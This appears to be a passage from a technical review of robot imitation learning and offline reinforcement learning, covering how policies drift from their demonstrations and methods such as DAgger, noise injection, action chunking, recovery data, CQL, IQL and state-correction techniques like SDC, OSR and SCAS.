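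GPT-6 Astra corrected most failed grasps but only about one in three alignment errors, such as a connector held slightly off its socket. Episodes with one or two failed actions succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 75.1% for those with none. In 9.5% of its grasp failures, the model went on lifting or carrying with an empty gripper, like the simulated arm that missed its bowl and headed for the plate.

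## Which demonstrations and policy designs reduce drift?

Before deployment, engineers can change the demonstrations to include some of the states the policy will drift into. They can also change the policy's design so that the same demonstrations lead to fewer or less damaging errors.

### DAgger: expert labels for the learner's own states

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, takes its training states from the learner and its labels from the expert. Ross and colleagues describe the procedure:

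1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of these states with the action the expert would take there.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data and retrain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions during the runs. An untrained policy makes mistakes that later versions won't, so labels for the states it reaches may be wasted.

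Ross and colleagues prove that if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uH, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uHε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the average error, over the states from all rounds, of the single policy in the class that fits them best. The bound resembles the earlier linear one, but DAgger's training directly lowers the error rate in it. The proof assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds required grows with (uH)². The guarantee is also weak if u is large or if ε_N stays high, for instance because the policy lacks information the expert uses.

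DAgger needs an expert throughout training and requires running an unfinished policy, which could damage a physical robot. A planning program can label thousands of states quickly, but people find it hard to name the right command for a robot arm they are not steering. In a variant called HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong, and the person's actions become training data. Neither version can work from a fixed dataset alone, because nobody knows which states need labels until the policy has run.

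### Disturbing the expert

Noise injection produces examples of corrections without running the learner. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple version in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. At each step the expert chooses a command u, the robot executes u + σz, and the dataset records u. The vector z is random with length at most 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the expert's next command shows how to bring it back.

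Adding noise to the expert's commands would let the learner distinguish the two systems of Simchowitz and colleagues, which it could not tell apart because the relevant demonstrations all had x₁ = 0. If noise pushes x₁ to 0.1, one expert adds −0.12 to its usual command and the other adds 0.095, so a single disturbed step distinguishes them. The noise is also useful because a policy's errors enter the system through its commands too, so the noise displaces the robot in the same directions as those errors, and furthest where deviations grow fastest.

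If the noise is too small, the corrections are too slight to learn from. In the bound that Zhang and colleagues prove, the squared execution error is at most proportional to

H × (squared training error) / σ²

so halving the noise quadruples the bound. The bound holds only up to a noise level that depends on how smoothly the expert's actions and the system's responses vary. Noise also shifts the average path, so a policy trained only on disturbed runs may never learn the undisturbed one. Zhang and colleagues therefore mix clean and noisy demonstrations, which lets them use larger noise without this lasting error.

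On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues added noise of about 0.4 to commands that range from −1 to 1. Recording the noisy commands as labels ruined the cloned policy, but recording the commands the expert intended improved it. With large enough noise, a single round of data collection did about as well as DAgger and DART, a method that repeatedly adjusts the noise to resemble the learner's errors. The experts in these tests were trained networks that responded at every step. A person steering a shaking robot arm would react later, and Zhang and colleagues caution that uniform noise may not suit highly dexterous robots. Demonstrations with small disturbances also won't teach a policy to reopen its gripper after a missed grasp.

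### When is the noise necessary?

Whether a policy needs noisy demonstrations depends on whether the system is open-loop stable, meaning that small deviations die out exponentially without correction. A robot arm that receives target positions for its hand is usually open-loop stable, because a low-level controller pulls the hand towards the target from wherever it is.

In such a system, it can be enough to execute action chunks, which are sequences of actions the policy predicts from one observation. Suppose a deviation shrinks by 10% per step when left alone, but the policy's faulty response adds back 20% of it. If the policy observes at every step, the deviation grows by 10% per step and reaches 2.6 times its original size after ten steps. If the policy observes once and executes a chunk of ten actions, of which only the first is faulty, the deviation ends at 43% of its original size.

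Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the execution error stays within a constant multiple of the training error, however long the task is. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system. The theorem assumes that each chunk is a plan that would work in some stable simulated system, even if the simulation is inaccurate. Roughly, this assumption makes a faulty response fade within the chunk, as in the example.

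In an unstable system, the deviation grows between the policy's observations. No training method that uses only clean demonstrations can rule out exponential growth, so the demonstrations have to change. Injecting noise into them is enough if the expert can stabilise the system and both the expert and the system are smooth.

The experiments fit this division. In a simulated task of hanging a tool, where the arm received position commands, executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success. Predicting longer chunks without executing more of each one had less effect. The expert was deterministic and saw the full state, so the improvement did not come from handling pauses or hidden information. On HalfCheetah, which is unstable without feedback, executing chunks severely hurt performance.

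### Demonstrating recoveries

Policies need demonstrations of how to recover from larger errors, such as a dropped object, but ordinary datasets contain few. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of episodes.

An operator adds recoveries by watching the policy and taking over when failure seems imminent. The operator is instructed to first return the robot to a state that earlier demonstrations passed through (recovery), and then complete the current subtask (correction). The episode ends there, because the next subtask would otherwise start from a state that the policy had not reached by itself. Without the instruction to go back first, operators mostly tried to complete the subtask directly, and recordings contained three to ten times as many frames of correction as of recovery.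 With the instruction, the ratio was between one and two.

Going back undoes progress, but it lets the policy try again and usually takes less precision than finishing from an awkward position. For example, laying a shirt back on a table takes less precision than getting a hanger into its collar, because the shirt can lie in many workable ways. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the policy always gets back to a good starting point, it will succeed within three attempts 94% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the attempts as independent, and the RoboTwin tests showed that policies often repeat their failures.

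Hu and colleagues' two-armed robot, trained with 5 hours of data, hung a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75.0% on a similar task with about 89 hours. The robots and set-ups differed, and Hu and colleagues also trained on the policy's own unaided successes, which they did not count towards the operators' budget. In their more reliable comparison on a single robot, their method needed at most half as much data as complete demonstrations. It also consistently outperformed HG-DAgger. Policies that recovered more often also succeeded more often, but they came from later rounds and had more training data, so the correlation doesn't show how much the recoveries themselves contributed.

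Collecting recoveries on a robot is slow, because someone has to set up each failure, check it, steer the robot out of it and reset the scene. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead filmed people fixing such failures by hand, from the person's own viewpoint, which produced about ten times as many usable recoveries per hour. They trained policies for four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes, and tested them on a real robot, starting from failures.

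| Added to 50 ordinary robot demonstrations | Success from failure starts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% |
| 300 human recoveries | 8.8% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 52.5% |
| Both, mixed directly | 71.2% |
| Both, with the EgoRecovery method | 85.0% |

Human recordings helped much more once the robot had some recoveries of its own. In the full method, the network learns the size of the remaining correction from both human and robot data, but its direction only from robot data. A second output estimates whether the robot needs to recover, so that the correction does not disturb normal work.

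The test failures resembled those in training, so the results do not show recovery from new kinds of error. Hu and colleagues also warn that staged failures may differ from those a policy causes itself. Liufu and colleagues combine scripted failures, which cover many kinds of error, with failures from trained policies, where a planning program takes over and demonstrates how to recover.

Another approach is to let a program choose where to collect data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond Conservatism*, 2026) train a second policy to explore states where a world model is uncertain but from which the main policy can probably return. This explorer takes 150 of the 500 steps in a full training episode, and only the main policy runs at deployment. They report better imitation in simulation for the same amount of interaction, but the method still requires collecting new data.

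### What else do action chunks do?

The stability argument explains how chunks can help even when the expert is simple and the policy observes the full state. Lazzati and colleagues used human demonstrations to test other common explanations: that chunks reproduce people's smooth movements, that they reduce the number of decisions the policy makes per task, or that predicting further ahead helps the network learn better features.

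Lazzati and colleagues' main comparison is with a delayed policy, which chooses each action from an observation made several steps earlier. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, and it predicts each action separately. The table gives success rates in per cent on LIBERO and on four tasks from Robomimic, another simulated benchmark. For chunks and fixed delays, the rates are for the best length they tried.

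| Tasks | Single step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Chunks, several networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 90 tasks | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| LIBERO, 10 other tasks | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |

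On the 90 LIBERO tasks, delayed policies, which act on old observations, did better than chunks, so neither fewer decisions nor unbroken sequences of actions can explain the gain there. Old observations help with pauses, such as when an operator opening a drawer stops at the handle, because an image from before the pause gives a reference point. Across these tasks, the operator's action was easiest to predict from an observation ten steps, or half a second, old. But chunks also helped on tasks where old observations were no better than newer ones for predicting the action.

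Lazzati and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gain to compounding error. An older observation was recorded when the robot had made fewer mistakes, so it is more likely to resemble the training data. They assume that deviations do not grow by themselves and that the policy predicts equally well throughout the delay. In the worst case, the error of a single-step policy then grows like 2^H over H steps, while the error of a policy with chunks or delays of k steps grows at most like (k+1)^(H/k). For k = 10, this lowers the worst-case growth from 100% per step to about 27%. Zhang and colleagues assume that deviations shrink by themselves, which lets them guarantee that the error does not grow at all with chunks.

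On Robomimic, however, a fixed delay did worse than chunks. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to an ensemble effect, the benefit of combining several predictors whose errors differ. A network trained on chunks learns to predict the same action separately from the current observation and from earlier ones. To use all these predictions without executing chunks, they picked a delay at random at every step. Random delays came close to chunks on Robomimic and matched or beat them in three tasks on a real arm, with 50 trials per task.

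The ensemble explanation is incomplete. Averaging the predictions, a standard way to use an ensemble, lowered held-out error on Robomimic, but success on Tool Hang was only 42.2%, lower than with a fixed delay. So the random choice must help in a way that averaging does not. Training several separate networks helped more, especially on Transport, but it multiplies the amount of training required.

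Acting on old observations also makes a robot slower to react. At 20 steps a second, a policy that executes ten actions at a time can take half a second to respond when a bowl slips, and a policy with a ten-step delay always takes that long. Objects in these benchmarks rarely move unexpectedly, so the success rates probably don't reflect the full harm of slow reactions. At 50 to 60 steps a second, delayed policies performed worse than policies that execute chunks. Performance improved greatly when Lazzati and colleagues kept groups of five actions together, so unbroken sequences seem to matter at high control rates.

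### Consulting the demonstrations at run time

An ordinary cloned policy no longer uses its demonstrations once training ends. Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, propose DARP, which searches them at every step for the k recorded states closest to the current state s. For each recorded state sᵢ and its action aᵢ, a network f suggests an action, and in the basic version the robot executes the average:

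action = (1/k) × Σ f(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ − s)

The third input, the difference between the recorded state and the current one, can be familiar even when the current state is not. If a gripper is two centimetres to the left of every recorded position, its state is new, but the network was trained on many pairs of recorded states two centimetres apart. Pfeifer and colleagues examined six cases in which ordinary cloning failed and DARP succeeded. In each, the two policies began to diverge in a state less typical than 99% of the training data, while the differences were still within the normal range.

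DARP needs no new demonstrations. It raised success by 15 to 31 percentage points on six simulated manipulation tasks. Success rose from 54% to 85% at closing a drawer and from 47% to 72% at stacking cubes. The gain in stacking was smaller with human demonstrations, from 45% to 60%. On a real robot screwing a leg into a table, DARP raised success from 44% to 92% over 50 trials.

In another test, Pfeifer and colleagues took a failing run of a cloned policy and, at every tenth step, let DARP take over in a copy of the simulation. DARP could still score highly if it took over by about halfway through the run in the stacking task, or by about 80% of the way through in Hopper.

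DARP's results depend on how many neighbours it uses and how it chooses them. With very few, it did worse than ordinary cloning, and in the stacking task it did best with about 500 of the 4,200 recorded states. Randomly chosen neighbours worked poorly. A misleading measure of distance could also hurt performance, for instance if an image taken after a missed grasp retrieves recordings of successful grasps. The search takes little computation, raising the time per step from 1.4 to 4.4 milliseconds in the stacking task.

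### Leaving less often or returning more often

In the two-state model, a policy can spend less time outside its data by leaving less often or returning more often. Ge and colleagues' results suggest that these can improve separately. Adding 300 recordings of people completing the tasks raised the robot's success rate on normal starts from 37.5% to 45.0%. Its success rate on failure starts stayed at zero with these recordings and rose only with recovery data.

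Chunks, delays and ensembles probably work mainly by making a policy leave its data less often rather than by helping it return, though tests from normal starts cannot separate the two effects. Long chunks might even make the policy less likely to return, because the robot continues with its old plan after a miss. Noise injection makes a policy better at returning from small deviations. DAgger can do the same for any state the learner reaches, provided the expert knows a way back. DARP's takeover tests suggest that it also helps a policy return, at least while the robot is still fairly close to its data.

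An engineer who has only a fixed dataset has fewer options. Noise must be added while the expert is demonstrating, and both DAgger and recovery demonstrations need further work with an expert. Action chunking, ensembles and retrieval work with existing recordings, but they are unlikely to teach a robot to reopen its gripper after a miss if no recording shows it.

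## Does caution in offline reinforcement learning protect against unfamiliar states?

If a fixed dataset also records rewards, an engineer can use offline reinforcement learning instead of imitation. The learner can then combine the good parts of several mediocre recordings, but it has to estimate the value of actions that nobody tried. Errors in these estimates can also lead a policy away from the data, since it may choose an untested action only because the estimate is too high. Most methods therefore include some form of caution about such actions.

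### How value learning favours untested actions

Many of these methods learn a Q-function. Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For each recorded step, which consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards the Bellman target:

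target = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The action a comes from the data, but the maximum covers every action a′ possible in s′, including those missing from the data. The network has to extrapolate their values from whatever similar actions it has seen. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

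The estimates can do harm even if they are right on average. Suppose three actions in s′ all have a true value of 10, and the network estimates 10 for the recorded action and 6 and 14 for the two unrecorded ones. The average is correct, but the maximum is 14. With r = 0 and γ = 0.99, the target for the previous step is 13.86 instead of 9.9, and a policy that maximises Q will choose the action estimated at 14 whenever it reaches s′.

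The error can also build on itself. Consider a task that never ends and pays 0.1 per step, so that its true value is 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. If the network always puts some unrecorded action 4 above the recorded one, the recorded action's value settles where

Q = 0.1 + 0.99 × (Q + 4), which gives Q = 406

An agent that could interact with its environment would try the overrated action, receive less reward than predicted and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't test the action this way.

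Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents learned simultaneously from the same data, which only one of them had collected. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent trained on a million steps of expert behaviour soon came to prefer actions the expert would not take, and its value estimates diverged.

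### Forms of caution, 2018 to 2021

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy is BCQ, short for batch-constrained deep Q-learning, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. For a finite set of states and actions, the target becomes

target = r + γ × max of Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′ recorded in s′

In the three-action example, this gives the correct maximum of 10. With continuous actions, a generative network G proposes n actions that resemble those recorded in similar states, and a second network ξ adjusts each by at most Φ. The policy takes the best candidate:

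π(s) = the action aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the highest Q, where a₁, …, aₙ are drawn from G(s)

With n = 1 and Φ = 0 this is close to behaviour cloning, and with large values of both it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, leaves the policy free to choose any action but lowers the estimated values of actions that the data do not support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the training loss:

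penalty = α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

Both averages are over recorded states, and α sets the degree of caution. If the policy in the example always picks the third action, the penalty in s′ is α × (14 − 10), and lowering the inflated estimate reduces the penalty. Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value in the recorded states very likely doesn't exceed its true value.

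Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, never asks for the value of an unrecorded action during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a second function, V(s), on recorded state-action pairs by minimising

w × (Q(s, a) − V(s))², where w = τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s), and 1 − τ if it is below

With τ = 0.9, actions better than V(s) count nine times as much as worse ones. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, V(s) becomes 9, while the average is 5. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best recorded action. The target for Q is r + γV(s′), with no maximum over untested actions. Finally, IQL clones the recorded actions, giving better ones more weight through exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s))).

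MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, instead train a policy in imagined rollouts, which a learned model of the environment generates. They train several such models and treat disagreement between them, U(s, a), as a sign that the data are thin. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × U(s, a)

MOReL ends the imagined rollout with a large negative reward, −κ, as soon as the disagreement exceeds a threshold.

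### More selective caution

When the data are poor, caution can keep an agent from choosing a better action. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, illustrate this with a choice between two slot-machine arms. The recordings contain only pulls of the first arm, which pays out half the time. The models' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second arm, so an agent with a large enough λ always pulls the first, even if the second would pay out every time.

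Their own algorithm, NEUBAY, has no such penalty and controls overestimation with longer imagined rollouts. A rollout of H steps gives the target

target = the sum of H discounted predicted rewards + γᴴ × Q at the last step

With γ = 0.99, the Q estimate at the end of a rollout has 99% of its full weight after one step, 53% after 64 steps and less than 1% after 512. A long rollout therefore depends less on Q, which tends to be too high, and more on the model, whose errors compound. NEUBAY ends a rollout where its models' predictions differ too much, as MOReL does, but it doesn't add MOReL's negative reward. Across 33 simulated benchmark datasets, it was about as good as the leading cautious methods, and it achieved the best results yet on seven of them. On the realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage.

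DOSER, the method in *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), keeps the penalty but applies it to fewer actions. It uses a learned model to predict where an unrecorded action leads. If the predicted state is familiar and at least as valuable as the one the best recorded action would reach, DOSER raises the action's value. Otherwise, it pushes the value towards the lowest possible one.

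Staying close to the data can also fail when several people or programs collected it. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action is to drive into it. In *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) give more weight to recorded actions near the one the current policy would take, so that the policy can settle on one side. Their method scored highest on five of nine simulated walking and running datasets, averaged over ten training runs.

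Benchmark scores have risen since CQL. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026) compares ten methods on 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. CQL averages 67, and the other nine average between 70 and 89. The rollouts in these tests begin from ordinary starting states, so the scores do not distinguish policies that rarely leave their data from policies that leave and then return.

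### What a cautious policy does once it is outside

BCQ, CQL, IQL and DOSER train their policies only on recorded states. They differ in how they treat actions in those states, but with any of them, the policy doesn't learn what to do after a gripper has closed on empty air unless the recordings contain that state. Kumar and colleagues note that training never evaluates the Q-function in unfamiliar states, although the policy may still encounter them when it runs. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states and actions, BCQ is guaranteed to do at least as well as the policy that collected the data, but only from states in the data.

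BCQ's generative network still generates actions in an unfamiliar state, but these are extrapolations too, because the dataset has no recorded actions there for them to resemble. BCQ also trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which penalises next states where the two estimates differ. This makes the policy somewhat less likely to enter such states, but it doesn't teach the policy how to return to familiar ones.

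In the two-state model, caution therefore lowers the chance of leaving the data, ε, but does little to raise the chance of returning, r. It also can't prevent departures with other causes, such as a slipping bowl. Jiang and colleagues write that methods of this kind offer "little recourse" once the agent is in an unfamiliar state.

Rollouts in a learned model are a partial exception, because they let a policy practise in states that the dataset doesn't contain. If the model is accurate slightly beyond the data, the policy may learn to return from there to familiar states. But MOPO's penalty and MOReL's early ending of rollouts discourage it from going further, where the model's predictions would be less reliable anyway.

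In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) varied the amount and kind of training data across several methods and eight simulated environments. They found that the policies were often close to optimal in familiar states, and that their performance was limited by how well they acted in new ones. More caution in familiar states can't remove that limit. Park and colleagues recommend collecting data that cover more states, even if the data show worse behaviour, or continuing to train the policy while it runs.

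They also found that avoiding untested actions altogether can hurt performance. IQL's weighted cloning learns only from recorded actions. An alternative uses the Q-function to improve the policy's own actions while keeping them close to the data, and it did as well or better in 15 of 16 comparisons. For example, it scored 101 on a simulated running task, compared with 71 for weighted cloning, when both used IQL's values.

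Jiang and colleagues tested recovery directly by using external forces to push simulated robots into unfamiliar states. Their comparison includes RORL, a cautious method that also smooths its estimates around recorded states, but not BCQ, CQL or IQL. Under the largest force, RORL lost 47% of its normal score on HalfCheetah, 22% on Hopper and 30% on Walker2d. Three methods that explicitly train the policy to return to familiar states, among them SDC and OSR, lost between 10% and 28%. However, RORL still scored higher than SDC on all three robots because its scores were higher to begin with. The scores are averages over only four training runs.

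Getting stuck in a familiar state is a separate problem, and value learning could help with it even when the policy stays close to its data. Cowling's idle arm is an example. In a typical recording, one in 84 of the opening frames contains a movement. If BCQ drew ten candidate actions per step, at least one would be a movement in about 11% of steps, and the policy would take it if its Q-value were higher than that of waiting. The arm would then start after about nine steps on average. But waiting one step reduces the value by only 1% when γ = 0.99, so a small error in Q could keep the arm still.

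### Pessimism about states

A natural extension is to lower the values of unfamiliar states as well as untested actions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, do this with an algorithm called PessORL, which adds a second penalty to CQL's:

penalty = ε × (average Q in unfamiliar states − average Q in recorded states)

Here ε is the strength of the penalty, not an error rate. Both averages use the actions the policy would take. To find unfamiliar states, PessORL trains several models of the environment and measures how much their predictions differ. It puts the most weight on states where the predictions differ a lot and the estimated value is high. Li, Tang and colleagues prove that if ε is large enough, the average value is lower in unfamiliar states than in recorded ones. They argue that these lower values lead the agent to avoid unfamiliar states and recover from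 them.

The argument that caution protects against unfamiliar states is stronger for avoiding them than for recovering from them. Suppose a robot at the edge of its data can take a recorded action with an estimated value of 10 or an unrecorded one that leads to a state worth −5. It will choose the recorded action and stay within its data. But suppose the robot has already closed its gripper on air, and reopening the gripper, hovering and moving to the plate all lead to further unfamiliar states worth about −5. Any small differences between the three estimates may be noise, so the robot has no good reason to choose reopening, even though only that would let it try the grasp again.

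The values can guide a policy back to the data only if they rise step by step towards it. The theorem doesn't guarantee this because it compares only two averages. Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the data contain no information about rewards in unfamiliar states. The data also don't show where actions in those states lead. If a single action leads back to familiar states, a good model or a smooth Q-function might identify it, but a longer return requires correct estimates for several unrecorded steps in a row.

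PessORL has a further limitation when actions are continuous, because it then trains a separate network to choose them, and trains it only on recorded states. The Q-function may assign sensible values to states outside the data, but the network that chooses actions was never trained on those states.

### Adapting during the episode

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) argues that caution is the wrong remedy for some kinds of uncertainty. In its main example, an agent has to leave a room with four doors, three of them locked. A picture indicates which door is open, but the agent has learned from a limited set of pictures and may misread a new one. If it does, a policy that depends only on the current state tries a locked door. The door stays shut and the picture stays the same, so it tries that door again until the episode ends. Making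 the policy more cautious doesn't help, because trying the door most likely to be open is already the sensible first choice.

An adaptive policy treats the failed attempt as evidence. Several environments could have produced the same dataset, and the agent keeps a probability for each, called its belief. After every step it updates them:

new belief in environment M ∝ old belief in M × probability of the observed result in M

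Suppose the picture suggests probabilities of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% for the four doors. The agent tries the first door and finds it locked, so that door's probability falls to zero and the others rise to 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. The agent tries the second door next and, continuing this way, gets out after at most three failures. The static policy gets out in 60% of such episodes. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in some problems even the best static policy does far worse than the best adaptive one.

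Their algorithm, APE-V, trains several Q-functions, each representing one possible environment. During an episode, it gives less weight to the Q-functions that predicted the latest step badly, and the policy receives the weights as an extra input. An input that depends on the past could bring back the copycat problem, but during training APE-V draws the weights at random, independently of the recorded step, so the policy presumably can't use them as a shortcut for copying.

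In a version of the door task with real photographs, the adaptive policy could often succeed even if only one of its Q-functions was right about the picture. Ghosh and colleagues also tested it on simulated mazes that were not in the training data, with four training runs per method. After training on 200 mazes, it solved 31% of the new ones, compared with 23% for a cautious policy. After training on 1,000, it solved 79%, compared with 75%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gains on D4RL were small. For example, on one Walker2d dataset, APE-V scored 90 and the cautious method it builds on scored 88. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that these datasets rarely leave the agent with several clearly different possibilities to choose between.

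Adaptation helps only if one of the possibilities the agent considers is close enough to the truth. Eliminating three doors is useful because the agent already knows that there is a fourth. If none of its Q-functions gives a high value to reopening an empty gripper, a failed grasp will only shift weight from one wrong estimate to another. Testing unfamiliar actions can also lead to losses. In the slot-machine example, the adaptive agent earns slightly less than the cautious one when the unknown arm is worse, because it uses a few pulls to find that out. The loss could be much larger for a robot that tests an untried movement near a glass.

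Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the argument to policies that keep learning after deployment. They want offline training to leave a policy with some probability of trying uncertain actions, a memory of what has happened, and the ability to change course. They accept that some caution may still be necessary, and that overestimation returns when it is relaxed. They also point out that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves as it interacts, and propose testing each policy over several consecutive episodes in the same environment without resetting its memory.

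## Can a policy be trained offline to return to familiar states?

Cautious methods mostly leave a policy untrained outside its data. Other methods create unfamiliar states by slightly shifting recorded ones, then train the policy to choose actions there that lead back towards the data. In the two-state model, this should raise the chance of returning, r, without any new interaction with the environment.

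Suppose a recording shows a gripper moving from 10 cm to 11 cm along a table in one step. If the program shifts the starting point to 10.4 cm, the right correction is to move 0.6 cm instead of 1 cm. Finding that correction requires some knowledge of how actions change the state, and the methods differ in the source of that knowledge.

### SDC and OSR

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022) introduced state deviation correction (SDC) in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that a robot can be in an unfamiliar state from the first step. The simulated runner HalfCheetah starts each episode in a random position with 17 coordinates, but a standard dataset of a million steps contains only about 1,000 starting positions.

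SDC trains two models on the recordings. The dynamics model M predicts the state that follows a given action. The state-transition model U receives only the current state and generates the next states that the data would lead one to expect. For each recorded state s, the program adds random noise to get a shifted state ŝ. It then looks for a policy π that maximises the estimated value Q(s, π(s)) under the condition

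distance between M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) and U(s) ≤ 0.05

The policy's action in the shifted state should lead to roughly the same next state as the recorded action does from the original state. SDC still needs CQL's penalty to keep the values of untested actions from growing too high.

Predicting the next state is hard when a state has many coordinates. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it with a method called OSR. They train an inverse dynamics model, I, which receives two successive states and predicts the action that connects them. Given the shifted state ŝ and the recorded next state s′, it suggests an action, and training pulls the policy towards that suggestion by minimising

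KL( I(a | ŝ, s′) ‖ π(a | ŝ) )

where KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. Under smoothness assumptions, they prove that this has the same solution as making the next states from ŝ match those that the data show from s.

Jiang, Yao and Tan train the inverse model by pairing each shifted state with the original action, which seems to weaken the correction. In the example, the model would learn from a false record in which moving 1 cm takes the gripper from 10.4 cm to 11 cm. The error is tiny when the noise is tiny, and the model also trains on the true records. But the shifted examples don't contain a correction, so any correction has to come from how the model generalises.

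### SCAS: returning to better states

If much of the data shows poor behaviour, returning to just any familiar state may not help. Mao and colleagues therefore weight each return by how good its destination is. Their method, SCAS, minimises

exp(α × (V(s′) − V(s))) × ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖²

where V estimates the total future reward from a state and α, which they set to 5, controls how much value matters. This term gets a quarter of the weight in the policy's training objective, and maximising Q gets the rest.

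To see the weighting at work, take the gripper at 10 cm again, with invented numbers throughout. Two recordings pass through this state. One continues to 11 cm, closer to a bowl, and the other goes back to 9 cm. Let the values be 1.0 at 10 cm, 1.2 at 11 cm and 0.8 at 9 cm. The weights are then exp(5 × 0.2) = 2.72 for moving forward and exp(5 × −0.2) = 0.37 for moving back. If the program shifts the gripper to 10.4 cm and the hand moves exactly as commanded, the loss for an action a is

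2.72 × (10.4 + a − 11)² + 0.37 × (10.4 + a − 9)²

It is smallest at a = 0.36, which takes the gripper to 10.76 cm. With α = 0, both recordings would count equally and the gripper would go back to 10 cm.

The example also shows a weakness of squared error, which averages the recorded outcomes. If some drivers passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the average could lead straight into it. A larger α gives more weight to the better outcome (at α = 10 the gripper would reach 10.96 cm), but in experiments α = 10 did worse than α = 5. Mao and colleagues suspect that the larger value makes training noisier.

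The same term discourages untested actions in familiar states. For a finite, deterministic environment and without noise, Mao and colleagues prove that an exact version of the term is optimised by

π(a|s) ∝ exp(α × V(next state)) × β(a|s)

where β(a|s) is how often the recordings show action a in state s. An action that nobody took has β = 0, so the policy never takes it. In experiments, SCAS's value estimates stayed close to the rewards the policy actually earned, while those of SDC and OSR diverged once Mao and colleagues removed the CQL penalty.

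### How far did the tests push the agent?

Zhang, Shao and colleagues tested SDC on a square map two units wide, where an agent had to get round an obstacle. Every recording started at a height of at most 0.8, and the tests started between 0.8 and 0.9. SDC did far better than CQL and another cautious method, which mostly repeated the recorded actions and failed to get round the obstacle. Still, the agent was never more than 0.1 units above the recorded starting area.

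Jiang, Yao and Tan knocked three simulated robots off course with up to 20 random actions. In a separate test, they trained a generative network to produce realistic states where the behaviour policy would be most uncertain, then started the robots in those states. The table gives the results of both tests in per cent.

| Robot | Score lost after 20 random actions: CQL | SDC | OSR | Recovery from generated states: CQL | OSR |
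|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 33 | 18 | 3 | 34 | 70 |
| Hopper | 51 | 21 | 6 | 39 | 89 |
| Walker2d | 47 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 32 |

The generated states are the better evidence because they don't come from the kind of noise used in training. OSR roughly doubled the recovery rate from these states, though Walker2d still failed to recover about two times in three. It is hard to tell how far the random actions pushed the robots. Jiang, Yao and Tan give the size of these actions as only 0.001, whereas Mao and colleagues used 0.5 in a similar test. SCAS lost less of its score in that test than CQL and SDC did.

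Mao and colleagues also ran a test much further from the data. They removed every recording that entered one quarter of an open room, then started a simulated ball in that quarter. SCAS got the ball out in 23 steps on average, while IQL, which isn't trained to return, took 38. Extrapolating is easier here than it would be for a robot picking up a bowl, because in an open room an action that works at the edge of the data probably works further out too.

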